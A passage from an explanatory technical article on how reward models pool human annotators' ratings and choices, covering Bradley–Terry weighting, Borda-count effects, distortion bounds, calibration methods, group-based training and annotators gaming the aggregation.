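In principle, a lottery among people with fixed chances can lose almost all the available average utility when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees with them. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no pattern this extreme in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, pooling left some people worse off than if the chatbot had chosen at random. The policy that maximised average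 utility also did this, so harm to some individuals isn't enough to show that pooling gave them the wrong weight.

### How consistency changes a person's weight

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each person counts when the answers differ in many ways at once. They describe the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, x, which might record how much longer and more polite one answer is than the other. Another list, θ, records how much a person values each feature. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives the difference in utility for that person, x·θ. For example, if answer A is longer by 2 and politer by 1, and someone values length at −0.5 and politeness at 2, the difference is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 2 = 1. The Bradley–Terry function, σ, turns this into a 73% chance of choosing A.

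A pooled reward model has a single list, θ̂, for everyone. Fitting adjusts θ̂ until the predicted choices match the actual ones, on average, for every feature:

average of σ(x·θ̂) x = average of σ(x·θ) x

The left side is an average over comparisons, and the right side is an average over both comparisons and people.

The next step assumes that the differences between answers follow a bell curve centred on zero. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that the features are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. A result known as Stein's lemma then gives, for any one person:

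average of σ(x·θ) x = (average of σ′(x·θ)) × θ

Here σ′ is the steepness of the Bradley–Terry curve. Applying the lemma to both sides of the fitting condition gives:

(a positive number) × θ̂ = average over people of (weight × θ)

weight = average of σ′(x·θ) = average of p × (1 − p)

where p is the person's chance of choosing answer A in a given comparison. The quantity p × (1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to pick either answer, 0.09 for someone who picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. So the pooled model averages people's preferences, but multiplies each person's by the average variance of their choices.

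Pooling gives people who choose decisively a smaller multiplier, but it does not ignore them, even when they are completely decided. A person's contribution to the pooled model is the multiplier times θ, and θ is larger for people whose preferences are stronger. Aouad and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that pooling discounts decisive people and, in the limit, ignores those who are completely decided.

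Let s be the standard deviation of a person's utility differences across all the comparisons. As s grows, the person hesitates only over pairs they value almost equally, and the share of such pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/s. The multiplier therefore approaches 0.40/s. The size of θ is s, so the contribution levels off at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

| s | How often the person picks the answer they value more | Multiplier | Contribution (s × multiplier) | Contribution relative to s = 1 | Relative contribution under average utility |
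|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.236 | 0.118 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.207 | 0.207 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.091 | 0.365 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.020 | 0.397 | 1.9 | 20 |

Hesitant people therefore have less influence than decided people, but decided people have less influence than they would under average utility. Someone with an s of 4 has 1.8 times the influence of someone with an s of 1. One person, one vote would give them equal influence, and average utility would give the more decided person four times as much. No matter how strongly someone feels, they have at most about 1.9 times the influence of a person with an s of 1.

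The joke example fits this pattern. The joke would get 73% of the choices if pooling ignored the 30% of users who hated it. Those users bring its share down to 52%, but they can't bring it much lower however strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result also supports this, since people who always choose what they prefer count according to how many judgements they give.

The table treats every difference in consistency as a difference in strength of feeling. If that is right, pooling gives hesitant people slightly more influence than their weak preferences warrant by the standard of average utility. But if Sam cares as much as Ruth and chooses less consistently because he is tired or in a hurry, he gets too little weight by both standards. Liu and colleagues also note that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others, in which case that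 person's influence would vary too.

Differences between real answers may not follow a bell curve, and if they don't, pooling may not reduce to one multiplier per person. The cap on a person's influence holds either way, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

### Mild words and firm choices

Someone who understates everything may still make perfectly consistent choices. Ruth might call the better answer "not bad" and pick it every time, while Sam calls it "fantastic" but often clicks the wrong button. Averaging their ratings would then give too little weight to Ruth, and pooling their choices would give too little to Sam.

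This example again has 100 people, each with an underlying margin of 1. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B, so A should win by both standards. Restrained people have a slope of 0.5 and emphatic people a slope of 1. Consistent people choose as if their margin were 2, so they pick the answer they prefer 88% of the time. Erratic people choose as if their margin were 0.5, so they pick the answer they prefer 62% of the time.

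| The 60 who prefer A | The 40 who prefer B | Average voiced margin for A | A's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained and consistent | Emphatic and erratic | −0.1 | 68% |
| Emphatic and erratic | Restrained and consistent | +0.4 | 42% |

When the majority is restrained and consistent, averaged ratings wrongly favour B, while pooled choices correctly favour A. When the majority is emphatic and erratic, averaged ratings correctly favour A and pooled choices wrongly favour B. Moving from ratings to choices therefore helps people who understate, but it can hurt people who choose carelessly. Adding strength labels to the choices brings back differences in slope, so a person could lose influence either by understating or by choosing carelessly.

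There is little evidence on whether emphatic people tend to be erratic. Extreme responders in Henninger and colleagues' game gave more variable mood ratings, which hints at a link, but rating one's mood is very different from choosing between two answers.

### How other answers affect the result

When annotators compare more than two answers, a person's influence also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

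Suppose 60 of 100 people like answer A best, then B, then C. The other 40 like B best, then C, then A. Everyone always chooses the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have won 60 to 40. Nobody prefers C to B, but including C changes the winner because the two groups rank it differently. The 40 people rank C between B and A, so they place B two ranks above A, while the 60 people place A only one rank above B.

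The Borda count in effect measures how strongly someone prefers one answer to another by how many answers they rank between the two. That is reasonable if the list covers a wide range of quality. But if answer C is only a clumsier version of answer B, its place in the ranking is almost no evidence of how much anyone cares about the choice between answers A and B. A developer could change whose preferences win by generating many near-copies of one answer, without asking anyone a new question.

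People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this have a reason to misrepresent their views.

For people who always choose what they prefer, the Borda count replaces utility with something like a percentile. An answer's score from Ruth rises with the share of the other answers she likes less. Her offset and slope don't matter, since neither changes how she ranks the answers. But a percentile doesn't show how far apart the best and worst answers are. If someone's utilities for the answers follow a bell curve, moving an answer from the average to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile by 34 points, while moving it from two standard deviations above the average to three raises it by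 only 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem using the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. For a minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college at all. A model trained on the pooled choices would learn to omit that information. But the researchers caution that average utility isn't always a safe alternative, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

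They also tested the theory with simulated choices between options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value an option at twice its number and the other half at nothing, so its average utility is still its own number. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but its Borda count is only about 0.5, because half the people put it at the bottom, while option 0.7 has a Borda count of about 0.8. The learned scores followed the Borda count. Pooling thus tends to penalise answers that some people love and others find worthless, which disadvantages the people who love them.

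Pooling does less harm when people disagree equally about every answer. If each person's utility for an answer differs from the average by a random, independent amount, with the same spread for every answer, pooled choices rank the answers in the same order as average utility, except under some unusual distributions. Students disagree about the Pell Grant much more than about most college advice, so it doesn't meet this condition.

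A model trained on pooled judgements can also rank answers in a way that matches neither group's judgements. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both.

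### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio they call *distortion*:

distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility of what the method chooses

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case over all possible populations. Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, and the chance that they choose A over B is σ(β × difference in utility). A larger β means everyone chooses more consistently.

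If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value when there are many possible answers:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

The squared value is an upper limit on the distortion of the Borda count. The same limit therefore applies to a pooled Bradley–Terry model when a developer simply picks the highest-scoring answer.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
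|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that the Borda count can't match the lowest possible distortion. When β is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the minimum.

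The proof of the minimum uses an example in which a small group cares a great deal about one answer. In the example, β is 5, and just under 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group picks A over another answer 99% of the time and everyone else does so 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so comparisons between those split evenly too.

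A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer. But if each person makes one choice, the data consist entirely of even splits, which don't show that the small group cares ten times as much as everyone else. No method can then find A except by luck, which is unlikely when the list is long.

Asking the same person again can help, whereas asking more people only measures the even splits more precisely. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show that a person's consistency when repeatedly comparing the same pair reveals how strong their preference is. The number of repeats the best methods need grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap in average utility they must detect. This result assumes that each repeat is a fresh judgement and that everyone has the same known β, but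 real people may remember their last answer and differ in how carefully they choose.

Data of this kind are scarce. Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, asks visitors to compare two anonymous models' answers and ranks the models by their votes. According to Aiyer and Shao, its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The leaderboard fits the same kind of pooled Bradley–Terry model, so Gölz and colleagues' limits also apply to it. The top-ranked model might therefore give users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked model, although the limits don't show that this has happened.

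### When a tiny group can win

Pooling can also give a small group far too much influence. This can happen because developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such a limit the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Their construction works roughly like this, with β as 5 and invented numbers:

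| Answer | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

C is by far the best answer, but if the original chatbot almost never gives it and the limit on training keeps it rare, the realistic choice is between A and B. A's average utility is more than six times B's, and annotators would choose A over B 71% of the time.

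If annotators compare A and B with C hundreds of times as often as with each other, the comparisons with C determine the scores. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the 3% choose B over C almost every time. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training moves the chatbot towards the answer that has no value to 97% of people. The example works only if the compared answers are very different from those the chatbot usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two sets of answers match.

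### Losses outside the worst case

These limits are for worst-case populations, and losses are smaller in more realistic tests. Aouad and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people, based on long interviews with real Americans, and had it judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. A pooled Bradley–Terry model disagreed with the simulated people's average utility on about 12% of the pairs. This rose to 18% when the researchers increased the variance between the simulated people twelvefold. Some of these errors probably come from limited data, since the model had to estimate 2,880 numbers. Simulated people may also disagree less than real ones.

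Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person, then measured distortion separately for different groups of drinkers. With Nash learning, which has the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, so part of that figure may reflect how people use a rating scale.

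## Which corrections for differing scales work, and what do they cost?

Correcting for an annotator's habits makes their ratings easier to predict, but it doesn't improve predictions of which answer they prefer. Other corrections can change what a chatbot learns to say, but they need more data about each person or an assumption about why people differ. Most also discard real differences in how much people care.

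### Calibrating each annotator's ratings

Raj's method fits the offset-and-slope model to each annotator, then moves the result towards the average annotator. It has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's choices, and use it to score the answers that each annotator rated.
2. For each annotator, find the straight line that best predicts their ratings from those scores. The line gives an offset and a slope.
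3. Estimate how much offsets and slopes really vary between people, by taking the variance of the fitted values and subtracting what noise alone would produce.
4. Move each annotator's offset and slope towards the population average. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves.

Statisticians call the last step *shrinkage*, and it uses this formula for the offset and the slope separately:

weight = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + noise variance for this person)

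adjusted value = weight × person's own value + (1 − weight) × population average

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers from 0 to 100. The variance between people was 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes. Ratings typically differed from the population's line by 23.5 points.

Suppose Ruth has rated 10 answers, and the reward model's scores for them have a variance of 1. The noise variance for both her offset and her slope is then 23.5² ÷ 10, or 55.2. On a 100-point scale, her own line has an offset of 40 and a slope of 5. Suppose also that the population averages are 60 and 10, the same as Sam's offset and slope.

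- Weight on her own offset: 115.7 ÷ (115.7 + 55.2) = 0.677
- Adjusted offset: 0.677 × 40 + 0.323 × 60 = 46.5
- Weight on her own slope: 26.2 ÷ (26.2 + 55.2) = 0.322
- Adjusted slope: 0.322 × 5 + 0.678 × 10 = 8.4

Raj measures scores from each person's own average, so the offset is Ruth's expected rating for an answer with an average score. For an answer that scores 1 higher, the population's line predicts 70 and Ruth's own line predicts 45. The adjusted line predicts something in between, and gets closer to 45 as she rates more answers:

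| Answers Ruth has rated | Adjusted offset | Adjusted slope | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.8 | 9.0 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 46.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 |
| 50 | 41.7 | 6.5 | 48.2 |

Her offset moves away from the average faster than her slope does, because people's offsets differ more, relative to the noise.

### What calibration improves

Raj fitted lines to part of each person's ratings and used them to predict the rest, for 1,394 PRISM participants. The error in this table is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight:

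| Method | Error, in points out of 100 | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated scores | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Each person's own line | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Each person's line after shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing how high a person's ratings usually are. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated harmfulness, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%, but adjusting offsets alone or slopes alone made predictions worse.

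The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when he predicted ratings in conversations he had left out entirely. In the second test, a rival method that sorts annotators into learned types achieved 8.13%, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

Calibration cannot change how often the model picks the answer a person prefers, as long as that person's slope is positive, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Accuracy was 68.34% before and after calibration. The fit to people's choices, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, improved by 5.7% on average. A minority of people accounted for this gain, and the typical pair hardly changed.

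Accuracy can change if a developer relabels the training data with the calibrated scores and trains a new model on it. Raj reports gains of 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points from doing this with two language models, although the smaller gain comes from a single run.

The method's average result also hides its failures, since 28.1% of people got worse predictions than before. Someone with few ratings and very unusual habits is especially at risk, because shrinkage moves their line a long way towards an average that doesn't fit them. The method needs at least five ratings from a person, and with about three it does worse than using one line for everyone. (A person's own line, without shrinkage, needs about 20 ratings to do as well as that shared line.) Developers can't use a new annotator's demographic details instead, because those details explain almost none of the variation.

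Calibrating with some reward models makes the results much worse. Raj trained four language models to score how coherent an answer was, then applied the same calibration. It reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B and by 171% with Llama-3-8B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive. The two models that increased the error gave every answer nearly the same score, though this may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. The test used five qualities of an answer in place of five raters, so it is weak evidence of how often calibration would fail with real people. On the two datasets with real raters, calibration helped with all three reward models that Raj tried.

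Raj uses the lines to predict each person's ratings, which erases nothing. To pool the ratings, a developer would have to invert the lines, subtracting each person's offset and dividing by their slope. Like standardising, dividing by slopes would remove real differences in how much people care. Subtracting only the offsets is safer when everyone rates the same answers, and it keeps most of the gain in PRISM.

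### Weighting annotators by consistency

A choice between two answers contains no offset, so corrections for choices adjust each person's consistency instead. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the gap between two scores by a number for each annotator. They let this multiplier depend on facts about the annotator, such as age or gender. They estimate the scores and multipliers by alternately adjusting one while holding the other fixed. Part of the multiplier has to be known in advance, because doubling every multiplier and halving every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

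The multiplier also changes how much influence a person has. During fitting, each choice pushes the chosen answer's score up, relative to the other answer's, by an amount proportional to

multiplier × (1 − predicted probability of that choice)

Suppose A and B start with equal scores and an annotator picks A. The predicted probability of that choice is 50%, so the push is 1 if the annotator's multiplier is 2, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. If the multiplier is −0.5, the push is −0.25, so choosing A counts as evidence for B.

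That is sensible if everyone agrees about what makes a good answer and some people choose carelessly. Liu and colleagues describe the multiplier as a measure of "rationality" or expertise, and interpret a zero or negative value as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But their model has one set of scores for everybody, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a minority taste. If most people prefer long answers and one group reliably prefers short ones, that group may get a negative multiplier. Its choices would then push the reward model towards the long answers the group dislikes.

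A low multiplier is also ambiguous, since it may reflect weak feeling or tiredness. Giving a tired person's choices less weight reduces noise in the scores, but leaves that person with even less influence than ordinary pooling does.

### When restraint looks like unreliability

A person who chooses between two answers can't be penalised for mild wording. That can happen, however, when developers turn ratings into choices. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for MENTAT, a dataset of decisions in psychiatry. Eight clinicians used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how valid each of five possible answers was. For every pair of answers, the researchers recorded the one with the higher rating as the winner and ignored ties. They then fitted this formula:

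probability that a clinician rates A above B = 1 / (1 + e^−(offset + slope × (score of A − score of B)))

The slope has the same function as Liu and colleagues' multiplier. The offset raises or lowers the probability that the clinician prefers the first answer in a pair. It does not represent their baseline, which cancels out when the clinician compares two answers.

Suppose Ruth and Sam both rate two answers whose true quality differs by one unit. Ruth's slope is 5 points and Sam's is 10, and each places the slider with a random error of about 5 points. Sam rates the better answer higher about 92% of the time, but Ruth does so only about 76% of the time, because the same error is larger relative to the gap between her ratings. The formula gives her a smaller slope, and therefore less influence, although she judges quality just as well as Sam. This problem disappears if Ruth's random errors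 are also half the size of Sam's.

Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between clinicians were legitimate, since some experts are stricter than others. As a precaution, they kept every slope between 0.5 and 2, so no clinician's slope could be more than four times another's, and added a penalty that pulled each slope towards 1. They report that removing the limits made no significant difference.

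Weak evidence suggests that the extra numbers helped. The answer the question's writer intended as best always ranked in the top three under this model, but sometimes ranked lower under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But these questions were meant to be ambiguous, so agreeing with the writer is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues change how the reward model learns from choices and leave the annotators alone. Ordinary training penalises the model according to how improbable it considered each choice. Their *sign estimator* looks only at whether the model ranked the two answers in the same order as the annotator:

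loss = −1 if the chosen answer has the higher score, and +1 if it has the lower score

The best model is therefore the one that matches the most choices. In the earlier example, 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Standard pooling puts B first. The order A, B, C matches 60% of the choices between A and B, 60% of those between A and C, and all of those between B and C, an average of 73%. Moving B to the top lowers the average to 67%, so the sign estimator puts A first, as a vote between A and B would.

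Whether that is right by the standard of average utility depends on symmetry, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. If so, the answer with the higher average utility also wins more than half the choices. For example, if half of users value A over B by 4 and half value B over A by 2, A's average utility is higher by 1, and A gets 55% of the choices.

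The assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. The sign estimator is based on which option wins most of the choices, so it would score the chatbot's joke favorably, since the joke won 51.7% of the choices despite its negative average utility. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of example to show what is wrong with standard training, but their own method doesn't solve the problem.

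This loss is also harder to train with because it changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training goes on. In theory, the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for many common statistical methods.

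The researchers tested the method on their 200 simulated people. Disagreement with those people's average utility fell from about 12% of pairs to 8%. The angle between the model's preferences and the simulated average fell from 63° to 41°, where 0° would be a perfect match and 90° would mean no relationship. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But one language model played all 200 people, and it may have produced fewer minorities with intense preferences than a real population contains.

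The sign estimator, which needs no record of who made which choice, also did better than a method that tracked individuals and sorted them into groups with similar tastes. Sorting them into two groups improved on standard training, but three or five groups made the results worse, perhaps because each group then had too little data.

### Using each rater's own order

Ratings can also lose their scale and keep only their order. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, collected ratings from 1 to 5 for about 114,000 AI-written critiques of edited images. They replaced each rating with its position among all the ratings that the same person had given:

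percentile = share of ratings below this one + half the share of ratings equal to it

Suppose 70% of Ruth's ratings are 3 or lower and 25% are 4s. The percentile of her 4 includes half of the 4s, so it is 0.70 + 0.125, or 0.825. If 60% of Sam's ratings are 4 or lower and 40% are 5s, his 5 has a percentile of 0.60 + 0.20, or 0.80. Ruth's 4 therefore counts as a slightly higher rating than Sam's 5. The researchers averaged the raters' percentiles for each critique, then converted the result to a bell-curve scale. Ruth's and Sam's percentiles average 0.81, which is 0.89 standard deviations above the middle.

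Percentiles correct for uneven steps in a rater's scale as well as for offset and slope. If Ruth treats the step from 4 to 5 as much larger than the step from 2 to 3, her percentiles are the same as if the steps were equal. In Chen and colleagues' data, the method predicted left-out ratings slightly better than raw averages or standardised ratings did. Like standardising, it depends on raters having judged a similar mix of work.

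The researchers had also removed one of their five raters, who gave high scores with almost no variation. Such a person may be careless or may think that nearly everything is good. Removing them loses little in either case, because nearly identical ratings contain almost no information about which critique is better.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* applies the same principle during training. People label clips of a simulated robot with ordered categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The computer takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by the reward model's scores, and penalises the mean squared difference between the ranks and the category numbers. If clips in categories 1, 2 and 0 get the ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

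An earlier method required fixed numerical boundaries between categories and pulled every clip towards the middle of its category. The ranking method needs no boundaries and lets two "good" clips have very different scores. Its guarantees assume that the rater never puts a better clip in a lower category. To use it with several raters, a developer would also have to compare only clips labelled by the same person, because one person's "neutral" may be another's "good".

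Asking people to choose between items avoids much of the need to correct for differing scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators who scored one item at a time had average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One used the end points for 10% of items and another for 81%. Annotators agreed more closely on the final ranking when they compared pairs. Each annotator's correlation with the consensus was between 0.78 and 0.92 for pairs, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. Comparing pairs didn't remove every difference in habits, since some annotators never declared a tie and others did so up to 26% of the time.

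### Giving different groups different answers

Every correction so far produces one score for everyone. A chatbot that has some information about its users can give them different answers instead. Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning, which needs only one choice per person and a record of the groups that person belongs to.

The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. Groups can overlap, so a young parent belongs to both "young" and "parent". When a new person arrives during training, the method blends the mixes for all of their groups. The person then compares two answers, and their choice is used to update the mix for each of those groups. After training, each user gets the blend for their groups. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require up to 1,024 models, many for combinations with hardly anyone in them.

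In the study of coffee drinkers, one of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group. A distortion of 1 means the result is as good for that group as its best single mix of coffees.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Equal mix of all four coffees, with no training | 1.12 |
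| Same learning method, but one mix for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 |

Learning one mix for everybody raised average utility but left the worst-off group with less than an equal mix would have. Groupwise learning did better for all six groups. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of drinkers, so groups chosen without that knowledge might show smaller gains. In a similar study, a language model rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" using each of 16 persona descriptions, and worst-group distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07.

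Groupwise learning avoids the need to measure intensity when everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, because the chatbot can give them that answer. If members disagree, their choices still don't show who cares more, and the same worst-case limits apply within the group as in the whole population. The method also requires a product that can treat people differently, so it doesn't work for a public notice or a company-wide policy, which must have one wording for everyone.

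### Improving the worst-off group's result

In *max-min training*, the developer trains one chatbot for everyone but tries to protect groups that a majority would outvote. The developer fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to raise the average score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

This correction works poorly for the small groups that most need protection. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that a minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few choices to learn from.

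Mukherjee and colleagues let all the groups share a layer of the reward model that represents common tastes, and learn only how each group weights those tastes. They tested this with simulated groups that completed film reviews. When the minority was 1% of the data, its average score rose from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model that knew the true preferences. With school maths problems, sharing the layer helped minorities of 1%, 5% and 10% but hurt those of 15% and 20%, which had enough data of their own.

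More data cannot solve another problem, which is that max-min training compares the levels of different groups' scores. Choices reveal only differences within a group. Suppose group 1 scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while group 2 prefers B. Leaving aside any limit on how far training can move the chatbot, this is how often max-min training would give answer B:

| Group 2's score for A | Group 2's score for B | How often the chatbot gives B |
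|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 3 | 25% |
| 0 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% |

In the first three rows, the more strongly group 2 prefers an answer, the less often it gets that answer, because a few good answers are enough to bring it level with group 1. In the last row, group 2's preference is the same as in the second row, but each score is 1 higher. That change can't be detected from choices between A and B, but it eliminates answer B.

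Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result, that the worst-off group is the one whose scores differ least between answers. This holds only if the zero point of each group's scores is fixed, because adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is lowest without changing the differences between answers. With fixed zero points, a group whose statements or choices show only mild preferences would tend to look worst off and get extra help, whether or not it needs it.

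### Who can gain by exaggerating?

Annotators who know how a developer will use their answers may try to influence the result. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better outcome for themselves by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min training isn't strategyproof, and neither is a method that aims for the highest average utility.

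People can exaggerate even when they only choose between answers. Someone who slightly prefers polite answers can pick the politer one every time, which makes the preference look strong. Standard pooling limits the effect because it caps the influence of even someone who chooses with perfect consistency. A method that estimates each person's utilities separately and then averages them has no such cap. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, one dishonest annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting chatbot is almost worthless to the group.

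Making a method fully strategyproof can reduce utility even more. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person ignores everyone else, and the two options may both be bad.

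One compromise is for the developer to estimate how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then use the median, or middle value. Suppose five people value politeness at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.4 and the median is 2. If the last person claims to value it at 40 instead, the average rises to 9.6 but the median is still 2.

The median rule is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate people's values from limited data. It also assumes that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers more polite without making them longer. With enough annotators and enough choices from each, and under some further assumptions, it approaches the best average utility. But like the sign estimator, it doesn't account for how strongly a minority feels. In the joke example, the median is 1 because 70% of users give the joke that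 value.

Exaggeration can also still have some effect if a developer uses Raj's calibration to put ratings on a common scale. Suppose Sam, whose slope of 10 is average, starts doubling all the gaps between his ratings. With the PRISM figures and 10 ratings, shrinkage puts his slope at 13.2 instead of 20, so his corrected gaps are about 1.5 times as large as they should be. After 50 ratings, they are about 1.2 times as large. He could also rate normally most of the time and give 0s and 100s only to the few answers he cares about, which a single slope would not correct.

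If ratings are converted to percentiles, Sam gains nothing by stretching his scale, but he can still put a close rival to his favourite at the bottom. If consistency with other raters determines influence, he can agree with the majority on questions that don't matter to him and use the extra weight on those that do. With groupwise learning, he might claim to belong to a group whose answers he prefers. Max-min training gives a group a reason to appear badly off, which may mean understating how much it likes its preferred answer.

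### Comparing the corrections

Methods that give more weight to strong feelings usually do so for anyone who claims to have them, so the methods that best resist exaggeration tend to discard the most information about how strongly people feel.

| Correction | Data needed | Real intensity lost | Remaining way to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating offsets and slopes | At least five ratings per person, with a record of who gave them | None if used for prediction; much of it if the developer divides by slopes | Stretching the scale when ratings are few; saving extreme ratings for certain answers |
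| Weighting by consistency | Choices, with facts about each annotator or a record of who chose | Weak feeling looks like carelessness, and minority taste like error | Agreeing with the majority on unimportant questions |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous choices, but many of them | All of it, except what affects which answer wins most choices | Misreporting the order of several answers |
| Percentiles | Many ratings per person, of a similar mix of work | Everyone gets nearly the same spread | Ranking a rival answer last |
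| Groupwise learning | One choice per person, and group membership during training and use | Differences within a group | Claiming membership of another group |
| Max-min training | Many choices from each group | Intense groups can get less of what they want | Making one's group look badly off |
| Median rule | Many choices per person, with a record of who made them | How far people are from the middle | Very little, if the estimates are accurate |

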